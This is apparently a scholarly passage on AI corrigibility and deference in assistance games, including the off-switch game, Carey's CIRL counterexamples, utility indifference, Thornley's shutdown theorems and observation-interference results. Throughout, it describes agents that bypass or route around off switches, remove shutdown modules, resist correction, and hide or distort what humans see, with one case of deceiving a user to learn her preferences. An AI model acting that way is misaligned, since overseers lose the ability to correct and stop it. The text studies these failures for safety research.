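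People may also be unable to choose because the options are good in different ways, as in Raz's example of careers in law and music. Benavoli and colleagues represent this with several utility functions and rank one option above another only when it is better on all of them. By this standard, no alternative beats deferring to a rational human, but some alternative always beats deferring when the human is error-prone and the agent has no uncertainty. When each option is better on a different function, the agent is undecided. Benavoli and colleagues expect, but don't prove, that agents would defer more often in such cases, because several utility functions are harder to learn than one.

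Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that someone forced to choose between incomparable options may choose differently on different occasions, which makes her look irrational. An agent that assumes a single utility function would misread these choices. Benavoli et al. also note that developers of language models commonly collect preferences through forced choices, asking people to pick the better of two answers without letting them say that the answers are incomparable.

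This misreading can be enough to make Rob stop deferring. Suppose Alice can't compare the options in a fifth of the decisions Rob brings her. She picks at random in those cases and never errs in the others. If Rob asks everything twice, her answers will differ 10% of the time. If Rob attributes this to a constant error rate ε, it will solve 2ε(1 − ε) = 0.1 and conclude that she errs about 5.3% of the time. That is more than four times the error rate at which the 90% confident Rob stops asking about hotels. Yet Alice has made no mistakes, and she recognises her reasons as well as anyone could. Rob has lost receptivity to them because its model can't represent reasons that leave a choice open, and the pair then loses reactivity because Rob no longer waits for her answer.

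## Counterexamples with a wrong model of the human

When Rob counts Alice's undecided choices as mistakes, it updates its beliefs correctly but still goes wrong, because its model doesn't allow for options she can't compare. The same can happen with anything else a designer omits or gets wrong, such as a consideration she cares about, how her choices depend on her preferences, or the sign of a term in the reward function. This model misspecification differs from random human error, because Alice may be deciding well, and from ordinary ignorance, because more evidence may not correct it.

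### An objection that the model leaves out

Suppose Rob has found a hotel that is both cheap and quiet. The hotel's staff are on strike, and Alice won't cross a picket line. Rob can see the strike, but its designer never considered that a guest might care about one. Rob's model contains two equally likely hypotheses, that Alice minds price and that she minds noise. Under both, the booking is worth 20 to her, and she would approve it unless she made a mistake, which Rob expects 2% of the time.

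Booking at once is therefore worth 20 and deferring is worth 0.98 × 20 = 19.6, so Rob books without asking. If Alice hears about the booking and objects, Rob updates as follows:

P(price | objection) = (0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.5

Her objection is equally improbable under both hypotheses, so Rob's belief doesn't change. The booking still looks worth 20, and the only explanation for her objection in Rob's model is that she made a mistake. If Rob had assumed that she never errs, her objection would have had probability zero under both hypotheses, and Bayes' rule would have been undefined. A small error rate avoids this, but it also lets Rob attribute any objection the designer didn't foresee to error.

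Rob both asks and learns if he has a third hypothesis, with a probability of only 1%, that Alice objects to strikes and that the booking is worth −100 to her. Booking at once is then worth 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = 18.8, while deferring is worth about 19.4, so Rob asks. When Alice refuses, the probability that she objects to strikes rises from 1% to 33%, and a second refusal of a hotel with a strike would raise it to 96%.

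If the model leaves out Alice's reason for objecting, further objections can make matters worse. Suppose Rob also starts with a 1% probability that Alice answers at random. That probability rises to 20% after one objection to a hotel with a strike, 86% after two, and over 99% after three. Rob then has no reason to defer to her about any hotel it expects her to like, including hotels she would refuse for their price or noise, which are reasons the model does include.

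Before this happens, Rob may track her attitudes to price and noise very well. If she had minded noise instead of price, Rob would have learned this and changed its proposals. But it would make the same booking whether or not she objected to strikes. An agent can therefore satisfy the tracking condition for some of a person's reasons and fail it for others, and a test that varied only price and noise would not reveal the failure.

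### An agent with a sign error

The standard counterexamples to deference in assistance games measure agents against a list of requirements from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, the paper that prompted the off-switch game. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. For the simplified case of a shutdown button, they require that the agent's utility function:

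1. give it an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button;
2. give it no incentive to prevent the press;
3. give it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press;
4. give it an incentive to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise lead it to pursue its normal goal.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017; conference version 2018) shows how an assistance agent with a faulty reward function can break the first four. In Carey's games, the human recommends an action at each step and the agent decides whether to take it. The human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent has the correct probabilities for θ and assumes that the human recommends the best action at least 99% of the time. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus where there should be a minus in the agent's reward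 function, and the agent doesn't consider this possibility.

The first game has no button. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The faulty agent calculates 2 + 52θ instead, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human recommends. If she recommends the safe action, the agent has to treat this as one of her rare mistakes, as Rob did with the strike. In 5% of games, the reward function is faulty and θ is 1, so she loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other games are worth at most 2 to her, so the average over all games is at most 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6.

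Carey then adds a button and a series of safeguards, and asks each time whether the human has any strategy with a positive expected reward:

| Safeguard | What the faulty agent does | Requirement broken | Positive reward possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may shut down if told to | ignores the instruction | 1 | no |
| Programmers hard-wire obedience, and the agent can't avoid the button | shuts down when told to | none in this game | yes, 0.9 |
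| The same, but the agent can go round the button | goes round it | 2 and 4 | no |
| Shutdown earns the agent a large reward | shuts down | 3 | no, exactly 0 |
| Shutdown earns what the agent expected from continuing, and going round the button costs a little | leaves the button alone and shuts down when told to | none in this game | yes |
| The same, but going round the button gains a little | goes round it | 2 and 4 | no |

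Hard-wired obedience works because it doesn't depend on how the agent evaluates the instruction. The human recommends the safe action first and shutdown second. A correct agent takes the safe action, which is worth 1. A faulty agent takes the risky action and then shuts down before any harm occurs, which is worth 0. The average value is 0.9.

The protection disappears if the agent can avoid the place where the human can stop it. According to the faulty agent's model, a well-informed human would let it continue, but she sometimes gives mistaken instructions, which the agent would have to obey. That small risk is enough to make it take a detour around that place. A large reward for shutdown removes the motive for the detour, but the correct agent then prefers shutdown too, and neither agent does any useful work.

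The last two games compensate the agent for shutting down by giving it whatever it would have expected from continuing, so it loses nothing by obeying. The human is safe if the detour is worth slightly less to the agent than leaving the button alone, but not if it is worth slightly more, perhaps because the agent can reuse the button's parts. Carey notes that the detour could equally represent an agent removing the part of itself that carries out shutdown, so these games also bear on the fourth requirement.

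These games show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. Carey chose the 10% fault rate and the loss of 50, and with a smaller loss the average would be positive. The argument for taking the games seriously is that people need an off switch most when something else has failed, and a guarantee that requires the prior and the reward function to contain no relevant error doesn't hold in those situations. Carey adds that wrong priors and wrong discount rates can cause the same problems. *The Off-Switch Game* doesn't rule out any of this, since its theorem assumes that the agent's objective is the human's utility. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds that small changes to three other assumptions (that the game happens once, that the human is rational and that her feedback is free) can also produce agents that resist correction.

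One proposed check has the agent obey every instruction for a trial period, then act independently only if its model predicted the instructions well. Carey describes an agent that would pass this check and still fail because it represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. During the trial, it sees the human choose this action every time, exactly as predicted. Afterwards, it chooses the same action but always carries out the bad version. If the good version was shutdown, it will never shut down. The check compares the model's predictions with the human's behaviour as the agent represents it, so it can't detect an error in that representation.

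### When there is nothing left to learn

Carey's faulty agent is wrong from the start. A related objection concerns agents that start out very uncertain and then lose that uncertainty. In an early version from Soares and colleagues, programmers build an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it unsure what satisfies them, expecting to be able to complain if it behaves alarmingly. The agent would listen to people to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist attempts to stop it drugging them.

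Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an argument associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the fuller version. An agent considers three possible utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, and believes that the humans act on the right one. After it starts pursuing U₁, it sees its programmers reach for the off switch. It concludes that U₁ is wrong and assigns U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each.

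Suppose a compromise between U₂ and U₃ would score 50 on whichever is correct, while humans left to themselves would score 70. Shutting down is then better than compromising, even if the agent could score 100 by pursuing the correct function, because the humans are less capable but know what to aim for. So far this supports deference under uncertainty.

But the agent can also avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knows which function is correct, and then pursue that function. This scores nearly 100, which beats 70 unless studying the humans lowers the score too much. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. The prospect of learning therefore discourages deference, whereas in the off-switch game the agent could learn only by deferring.

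Making the agent believe that it can't learn the answer from people's behaviour wouldn't prevent this. The agent defers only because it expects people to act differently depending on which function is correct, and that makes their behaviour evidence. If no observation could settle the question, the agent would average over the functions it still considered possible and pursue the average as if it were a fixed goal. Similarly, if the programmers decide that the agent's learning rule leads to the wrong conclusion, the agent has a reason to stop them changing the rule, because the new conclusion would be wrong by its present rule.

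The obvious reply is that an agent that has learned what Alice wants need not defer to her. If Rob knows what she wants, and would have learned something different had she wanted something different, it satisfies both of Nozick's conditionals and tracks her reasons without asking her. But an agent that has converged on a false model of her also stops deferring, and it tracks at most the reasons its model got right. We therefore can't tell the two agents apart by whether they defer.

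The reply assumes that the human's true preferences were among the agent's hypotheses, that the agent's model of how she chooses was correct, and that it saw enough evidence to tell the hypotheses apart. It also assumes that her preferences stay the same after the agent stops learning, and that her decisions are valuable only for the information they carry. Chang would deny the last assumption when a person's commitment creates the reason.

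Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky argued over the first of these assumptions in an exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell answered that the agent becomes certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave every other goal a probability of zero. He also thought that "keep observing" is another action in the off-switch game, so an agent unsure whether the humans would allow it would ask them. If observing were guaranteed to be harmless, he argued, nobody would mind. Yudkowsky replied that an agent stops learning when it expects no more evidence worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He doubted that anybody could state a learning rule whose final estimate would be close to human values.

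Russell's point about observation is right if the human is rational and the agent knows it. She would allow any plan that benefits her more than shutdown does, so an agent that wanted to carry out such a plan could let her decide. It would prefer to resist only if it expected her to refuse a plan that is good for her. It might expect this because she sometimes errs at random, or because it has a wrong model of her preferences and so sees her correct refusals as errors. Resistance therefore requires some distrust of her judgement as well as the prospect of learning, and a misspecified agent can easily acquire that distrust.

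Russell added that an agent with a slightly wrong utility function might do very well. If pursuing it gave people 99.9% of the best attainable utility, they would be far better off than they would be on their own. That is true, but a function that is slightly wrong about most options may be very wrong about the ones the agent chooses. Rob's model of Alice is accurate for every hotel without a strike, and these may be 99% of hotels. If a strike empties a hotel and lowers its price, a search for somewhere cheap and quiet will find hotels with strikes much more often than 1% of the time.

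According to Astral Codex Ten, the central question is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. A prior broad enough to include the truth would deal with the strike and Carey's sign error. Whether such a prior would be enough in general depends on whether the agent could ever identify the truth from evidence of human behaviour.

### Preferences or irrationality

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a human as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. Her policy, p(R), specifies what she does in every situation. They argue that an agent could not work out R from this policy alone, even if it knew the policy perfectly.

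Many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy, so the policy alone can't identify the right pair. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, since a planner may ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. On that description, Alice's behaviour is a fixed habit and is no evidence of what she wants.

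A more instructive pair of planners does respond to rewards. A greedy planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and an anti-greedy planner always takes the one with the lowest. Apply them to two reward functions with opposite signs:

| | Rational Alice | Anti-rational Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the booking during the strike | −1 | 1 |
| Value of no booking | 1 | −1 |
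| What her planner selects | the highest value | the lowest value |
| What she does | refuses the booking | refuses the booking |

Rational Alice refuses because she objects to the booking, whereas anti-rational Alice would love it but always does what is worst for her. If their rewards are opposite for every action in every situation, the two will always behave identically. Each of Alice's choices is then equally probable under both descriptions, so Bayesian updating never moves their relative odds from the prior. Watching her in new situations doesn't help, although it does help with the more familiar ambiguity in which a rational person's behaviour in one setting fits several reward functions.

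When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The anti-rational pair needs little more than two added minus signs, so it is about as simple as the rational one. Pairs that treat the human as acting purely from habit, or as perfectly rational and wanting to do exactly what she does, may be simpler than a realistic account of her wants and biases. So a preference for simplicity can select the wrong pair. This part of the result is less rigorous than the first theorem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the correct pair could have the shortest program, and Armstrong and Mindermann rely on an informal idea of a "reasonable" language to exclude this.

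The result matters for deference because Rob's incentive to ask depends on how Alice's answers relate to her interests. Suppose a hotel is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to her. If Rob is sure that she is rational, deferring has an expected value of 5. If it thinks she is equally likely to be rational or anti-rational, regardless of what she wants, deferring has an expected value of zero, because she is as likely to approve a bad hotel as a good one. Rob could never move from the second belief to the first by observing her choices.

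Armstrong and Mindermann accept that nobody would seriously suspect Alice of being anti-rational, and point out that people often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally. They conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about how wants and behaviour are connected, and that an agent would have to be given these assumptions because it can't deduce them from observation alone. Like Spizzirri, they compare this limit with Hume's gap between facts and values. An assistance game contains such an assumption in P(a_H | θ), its model of how the human chooses.

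The practical difficulty arises when people's assumptions differ. Kozlovski's gambler may go to the casino because he values gambling or because he can't stop. An agent will classify the trips as a preference or a compulsion depending on the planner in its model, and it will predict every trip correctly either way. Either model can also accommodate his saying that he wants to stop, or that he doesn't, as further behaviour. Whether he has guidance control depends on which model is right, but the car will treat his instructions according to the planner its designer chose.

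### Making shutdown a matter of indifference

An agent whose beliefs about the human may be wrong beyond repair would be safer if its willingness to shut down did not depend on those beliefs. The oldest such proposal is utility indifference. Armstrong (2010) introduces it in *Utility indifference* with the example of an AI system whose motives are uncertain and a guard with a finger on a detonator. The guard gives little protection, because a capable system can take control of the detonator or the guard. The system would have no reason to do so if it were indifferent to the explosion.

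Soares and colleagues work this out for a shutdown button. They give the agent one utility function for when nobody presses the button and another, which rewards shutting down, for when somebody does. The difficulty is to set the size of the second reward. Suppose the agent's ordinary work is worth 10 to it and there is a 50% chance of a press. By sacrificing 1 from its work, it can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected utility is then:

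| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward is too low, the agent gives up utility to prevent the press, and if it is too high, the agent gives up utility to cause one. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. An agent whose reward is too high might do something harmful to frighten its programmers into pressing the button. In this example, the agent leaves the button alone if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25, because influencing the press would lose more utility than it gains. If influencing the press took no utility, the incentive would disappear only if the agent valued a press and no press exactly equally.

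They prefer this kind of design to adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button. An agent that gains by deceiving people will look for ways to mislead them that the penalty doesn't cover. They think it unwise to build a system that does this, even if its search is likely to fail.

Indifference makes the agent obey without requiring it to understand the human. If Alice presses the switch because of the strike, Rob stops, even though its model contains nothing about strikes. The drawback is that Rob would also stop if lightning pressed the switch, because it responds to the signal. Any responsiveness to reasons has to come from Alice.

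An indifferent agent also has no motive to help Alice use the switch well. Carey and Everitt (2023) observe in *Human Control* that such an agent need not preserve equipment it would use only during shutdown, make sure it receives the right instruction, or avoid creating other agents that disobey. A later version, causal indifference, calculates utility as if an outside intervention had set the instruction. This gives the agent a reason to prepare for either instruction and to avoid creating disobedient agents, but it still gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed. Rob and Alice together could then lose receptivity while remaining perfectly reactive, since Rob would obey whatever Alice said but could let her decide without mentioning the strike.

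Indifference is also hard to maintain in an agent that does anything useful. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about agents whose preferences need not fit any utility function. Under further conditions on how they choose:

- an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it;
- an agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences;
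- a patient agent will accept costs now to influence a later press, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

The second result explains why Carey's compensated agent was so fragile. If an agent is indifferent between two options, a small improvement to either one ends the indifference. Thornley contrasts indifference with a "preferential gap", which can survive a small improvement, as in Raz's choice between law and music. An agent with such gaps might avoid the problem, but Thornley cautions that, on a quick look, none of the theorems' conditions is one that designers could clearly relax while keeping the agent both safe and useful.

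### Obedience to a vigilant human

Carey and Everitt start from the outcome they want and ask what agent and human must do to secure it. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep its user talking. It could manipulate her into staying, or it could open a new window when she asked it to stop. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if three conditions hold:

- **Obedience.** The system would shut down if the human requested it, including any other agents it had created.
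- **Vigilance.** The agent ensures that she requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, continuing would be worse for her on average than shutting down.
- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down would not leave her worse off on average than a neutral level of utility, which they set at zero. Without this condition, an agent could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable.

They prove that such an agent never makes the human worse off, on average, than the neutral level:

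1. Consider each state of knowledge in which she might have to decide.
2. If continuing would be worse than shutdown, vigilance means that she requests shutdown and obedience means that she gets it.
3. In every other case, what happens is at least as good for her on average as shutdown.
4. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, and by the caution condition that is worth at least zero.

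The proof doesn't require the agent to be uncertain, have the right prior or even maximise utility. It assumes only that the human is vigilant, not that she is noisily rational, so a human who requested shutdown every time would qualify. The guarantee is weak, since an agent that never did anything could satisfy it.

The obedience condition has the same form as Nozick's conditionals. It concerns what would happen if somebody set the human's request to "shut down", including in circumstances where she never makes that request. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker condition, which requires only that the agent never disobey a request she actually makes. An agent could meet the weaker condition by ensuring that she never asks, so only the stronger one makes the agent track her request.

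A vigilant human requests shutdown when she has sufficient reason, on her information, to stop the agent. An obedient agent then shuts down, so the pair tracks at least those reasons. Carey and Everitt stress that the property belongs to the agent and a particular human together, which fits the Delft view of control. But someone must supervise constantly, and vigilance concerns only shutdown. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. If the cure outweighed the harm, a vigilant human would leave the agent running.

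They contrast this with "shutdown alignment", where an agent shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she says, but it still shuts down at the right times because it works out what she really values from her distorted request. It responds to her reasons but defies her signal, whereas an indifferent agent follows her signal without responding to her reasons. It is hard to describe the user as in control, even though the chatbot's behaviour would change if her values did. If tracking is supposed to be a form of control, it seems to require that her reasons reach the machine by a route she could recognise and use.

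Anyone trying to build an agent that meets Carey and Everitt's definitions still faces the difficulty of modelling the human. An agent that has to ensure Alice's vigilance needs some idea of when continuing would be bad for her. If that idea leaves out strikes, the agent may not recognise why she needs to know about one. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the usefulness of their algorithm depends on whether designers can approximate concepts such as vigilance and caution.

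### Ranking obedience above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the single reward with separate objectives ranked by priority. Its argument begins with an impossibility result about an agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward and has two special actions. One shuts the agent down, after which it receives zero reward forever. The other tampers with its reward, replacing all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any it could earn without tampering. For such an agent, no single reward can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment that contains these actions.

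Tampering achieves the goal of an agent that is built to receive a reward signal. Rob's objective is Alice's utility, and overwriting a number in its own memory wouldn't make a hotel any better for her. Tampering is therefore a less direct objection to assistance games than it may seem. It applies to Rob only if its programmers have in practice built it to maximise the number, which would be another misspecification, and perhaps a likely one.

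If obeying the switch ranks strictly above the task, no gain on the task can justify disobedience. A sign error in Rob's estimate of what Alice wants would then do no harm once she had pressed the switch, because that estimate would affect only a lower-ranked objective. This protection depends on the designers having specified the higher objectives correctly. A strict ranking also has the problem that absolute priority had for Lucy's car. Taken literally, it would make the agent give up any amount of useful work to make obedience slightly more likely, and in an uncertain world there is nearly always some way to do that. Designers would have to prevent this, for example by treating small differences in the top objective as ties.

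A ranked agent can respond to both the signal and the reasons. While the switch is untouched, Rob can infer Alice's reasons and act on them as an assistance agent would. Once she presses it, her reasons no longer affect what Rob does. Carey recommends a similar division, in which a small shutdown module with verifiable code overrides the rest of the system. Even if the agent's prior and reward function are wrong, it must have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within CIRL but doesn't construct one.

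With a working module, Alice can cancel the booking at the hotel with the strike. Rob will not understand why, and next month it may propose another hotel with a strike, which she will have to cancel too. The system as a whole responds to her objection only when somebody tells Rob's designers and they add strikes to its model. Rob must therefore let them change its hypotheses as well as stop its actions, even though the change looks like a mistake under its current hypotheses.

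## Proofs for humans who know less than the agent

Alice can't object to a hotel over a staff strike she doesn't know about. Theorem 1 excludes such ignorance by making her decision depend on U_a, the action's actual value to her. Suppose a hotel is worth 20 to her if the building work next door has finished and −20 if it hasn't. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the work is still going on, so she expects the booking to be worth −4 and refuses it. Rob has checked and found that the work is over, so booking would yield 20, while deferring to her yields 0. Alice's refusal is rational given what she knows, but she would have approved the booking if she had known what Rob knows.

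Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention unequal information only when the human knows more than the agent. Even an agent that knew the human's preferences exactly might lack a fact she has and choose a course she knows to be disastrous, so she would still need an off switch. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) allow either side to know things the other doesn't. They argue that the agents people would most want to be able to switch off are also most likely to know more than people do, because they compute faster and have more sensors.

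### A game with two private observations

The new game still has a single round:

1. Chance draws a state of the world, S, from a prior that both players know.
2. The human and the agent each receive a private observation that may depend on S.
3. They move as in the original off-switch game.
4. Both players receive u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it doesn't.

Asking does not lower the payoff, and both players know the rules and the payoffs. Garber and colleagues look for an optimal policy pair, which is a pair of rules, one for each player, with the highest possible expected payoff. This standard assumes the two sides coordinate perfectly.

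In their main example, Alice wants Rob to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Rob has a program for the job, which is equally likely to be a legacy program that works only on 1.0 or a modern one that works only on 2.0. Only Rob knows which it is. Not running the program is worth 0, and running it is worth:

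| | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If Rob always defers, Alice learns nothing about the program from its proposal. On version 1.0 she expects a payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses. On version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and approves. The average payoff over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

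Now suppose Rob runs legacy programs immediately and defers only on modern ones. Alice answers as before, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No other pair of rules does as well. An agent that shares a perfectly rational human's payoff can therefore do best by sometimes bypassing her.

Rob defers only because Alice has private information about the version. A modern program is worth 5 or −5 depending on the version, so leaving the decision to her raises its expected value from 0 to 2.5. With a legacy program, Alice would stop the run worth 3 and permit the one worth −1, because she can't see the program and has to allow for its being modern. Deferring would then be worth −0.5, while acting is worth 1. In the terms used for Theorem 1, the covariance between her approval and the action's value is negative when the program is legacy. If Rob forgot that she couldn't see the program,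 it might mistake her for the anti-rational Alice of Armstrong and Mindermann.

Under the optimal pair, Alice can infer from Rob's question that the program is modern. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) uses the same mechanism in a game where asking and overseeing both carry a penalty. If the agent asks in only one of two situations, the human can infer which one she is in. If it asks in both, she has only her prior to go on and must give the same answer in each.

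But the bypass doesn't depend on Alice drawing this inference. Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores what the agent's question implies. They consider this closer to how people reason in experiments when they can't coordinate beforehand. In the file example, Alice gives the same answers even if she ignores the implication, so Rob still does best to run legacy programs without asking.

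### When deference returns

Garber and colleagues prove that if Rob's observation adds no information about the world to Alice's, some optimal policy pair has Rob always defer. If Alice's observation instead adds nothing to Rob's, some optimal policy pair has Rob never defer. Neither result requires either player to know the whole state. The original off-switch game is an example of the first case, because Alice knows U_a and Rob has no private information.

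Rob can leave every decision to Alice if it can tell her everything it has observed, and it never needs to ask her if she can tell it everything she has observed. In the file example, both arrangements yield the best possible average payoff, (3 + 5)/4 = 2, so a designer comparing only payoffs has no reason to prefer the one in which Alice decides.

It would be natural to expect deference to increase steadily as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues disprove this with a second file example. The operating system is now 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, all equally likely, and the program is equally likely to be type A or type B:

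| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If Alice can see only the first digit of the version, she refuses on 1.x and approves on 2.0. Rob's best rule is to defer whichever program it has, and the average payoff is 6/6 = 1. If she can see the full version, Rob's best rule is to run type A at once and defer only on type B. She then refuses type B only on 1.0, and the average payoff rises to 8/6, or about 1.33. If Rob still deferred every time, the average would rise only to 7/6, because on version 1.0 Alice refuses whatever Rob proposes. The pair can avoid the crash, with its payoff of −5, and run the program in every other case only if Rob runs type A without asking.

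Making the agent less informed can also make it defer less. In another example, Rob offers to fix the bugs in Alice's code, which helps if Alice is a novice but may harm her work if she is an expert. When Rob can distinguish few, some and many bugs, it defers unless there are many. When it can only distinguish "few" from "more than a few", it defers only when there are few, because the large benefit of fixing many bugs outweighs the smaller risk of interfering when there are some.

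Limited communication can have the same effect. In the next table, Rob observes X or Y, each with probability p, or Z with probability 1 − 2p, and Alice observes 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. Each entry is the value of acting multiplied by the probability of Rob's observation, so the average payoff is a quarter of the sum of the entries where the action goes ahead.

| | Rob sees X | Rob sees Y | Rob sees Z |
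|---|---|---|---|
| Alice sees 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Alice sees 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Alice sees 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Alice sees 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

- If Rob can't send messages, it does best by always deferring. Alice approves only when she sees 4, and the average is 30/4 = 7.5.
- If Rob can choose between two messages, it does best by using them to tell Alice whether it has seen X or Y, and acting alone on Z. The average is 39.5/4, or about 9.9.
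- With three messages, Rob can report exactly what it saw and defer every time, for an average of 41.5/4, or about 10.4.

With two messages, Rob defers with probability 2p, which can be as small as one likes. It has three things to convey and only two messages, so not asking serves as the third. (The entry of 1.5 is 1 in the version that Garber and colleagues published. With 1, always deferring ties for best when Rob has two messages, so their example doesn't quite prove the claim. The change breaks the tie.)

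More information and more messages never lower the payoff when the human and agent play optimally as a pair, but extra information can lower it if the human ignores what the agent's questions imply. The examples show that deference can fall while the human's payoff rises, but not how often this happens, and Garber and colleagues ask whether such cases are natural. *The Oversight Game* (2025) interprets these examples as showing that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. "Resist" here means only that the agent acts without asking when this serves the human better.

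One reason to object, according to Garber and colleagues, is that the payoff may leave out some of what the human cares about. Alice might mind that Rob ran a program on her computer without permission, even if it worked. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adapts this game and secures deference through the agent's objective, partly by penalising moves that permanently remove future options. In the original file example, any agent that always deferred and could send no messages would give up 0.75 of the attainable 1.75. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how far one trusts the payoff table.

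### Agents that control what the human sees

So far the agent has taken the human's information as given. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study games in which the agent can change what the human sees. They count an action as interference if another action would have had the same effects and reward but given her a more informative observation. They ask whether an agent that fully shares her goals would ever interfere.

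Often the agent gives the human more information instead. In one example, Rob, the agent, installs software on a remote machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. Alice, the human, can then run an experiment worth 1 if the software is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the experiment's expected value is −0.5, so she doesn't run it. The best plan is for Rob to turn on logging first, so that Alice runs the experiment only if the installation succeeded, for an average of 0.5. Earlier work found that agents trained on human approval can have an incentive to hide error messages.

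Emmons and colleagues identify three motives for interference, one of which is to convey something only the agent knows. Alice asks for a list of the available versions of a software package, and Rob knows which are compatible with her other programs. If Rob can only remove entries from the list, it should remove the incompatible ones, so that whatever she picks will work. Every optimal pair in this game involves interference. The motive disappears if the agent has no private information or can send the human free and unlimited messages. Emmons and colleagues doubt that the second condition often holds in practice, because reading messages takes time, and because people and agents can misunderstand each other.

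This seems to contradict Good's theorem that free information never hurts. Whether Rob's shortened list gives Alice less information than the full one depends on whether she knows his rule. She learns less from it if she doesn't, but more if she knows that Rob removes exactly the incompatible versions. Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal pair without interference always exists if one judges the agent's whole policy this way, instead of each action separately.

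The agent may also interfere to learn what the human wants. Suppose Alice is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot whether a machine has graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only slightly about the brand of chip. If both machines have ordinary processors, her choice reveals only the slight preference. By making one of them look like a graphics machine, Rob learns the strong preference and can use it when scheduling later jobs. Alice would reasonably call this deception, though Emmons and colleagues avoid the word. Rob has no such reason to interfere if Alice plays optimally or if the two can exchange messages freely. But to play optimally, Alice would have to use her choice between two ordinary machines to signal her view of graphics machines, which Emmons and colleagues think implausible. They add that asking her before every decision would be cumbersome.

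The third motive, preventing mistakes, can arise even if neither side has private information. Alice must choose one of two settings for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual would tell her which setting is better and by how much, while a summary would tell her only the first. With the manual, she chooses between 1 and 0 half the time, and a noisily rational person often gets such a minor choice wrong. With the summary, she always chooses between an expected 4 and 0. At the level of error that Emmons and colleagues use, she averages about 3.93 with the summary and about 3.86 with the manual. If she made no mistakes, this motive would disappear.

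They also simulated a choice among five products, each worth the sum of two attributes, one that the human saw and one that the agent might see. The agent could hide products from her but not advise her. When the agent saw none of its attributes, each product it hid lowered the average payoff. Hiding products helped more as the agent saw more of its attributes, up to the point where too much of her knowledge went unused. When she chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products.

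That policy leaves her only one option. The agent still waits for her to choose and carries out her choice, so a record of its behaviour would show perfect deference. Evidence that an agent defers is therefore weak evidence of human control unless it also covers what the agent let the human see.

### Another source of information

In the off-switch game, the agent can learn about the objective only from the human's decision, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. An agent with another source of information gains nothing by bypassing a human who knows what the action is worth and never errs, but it can gain by bypassing one who lacks relevant facts.

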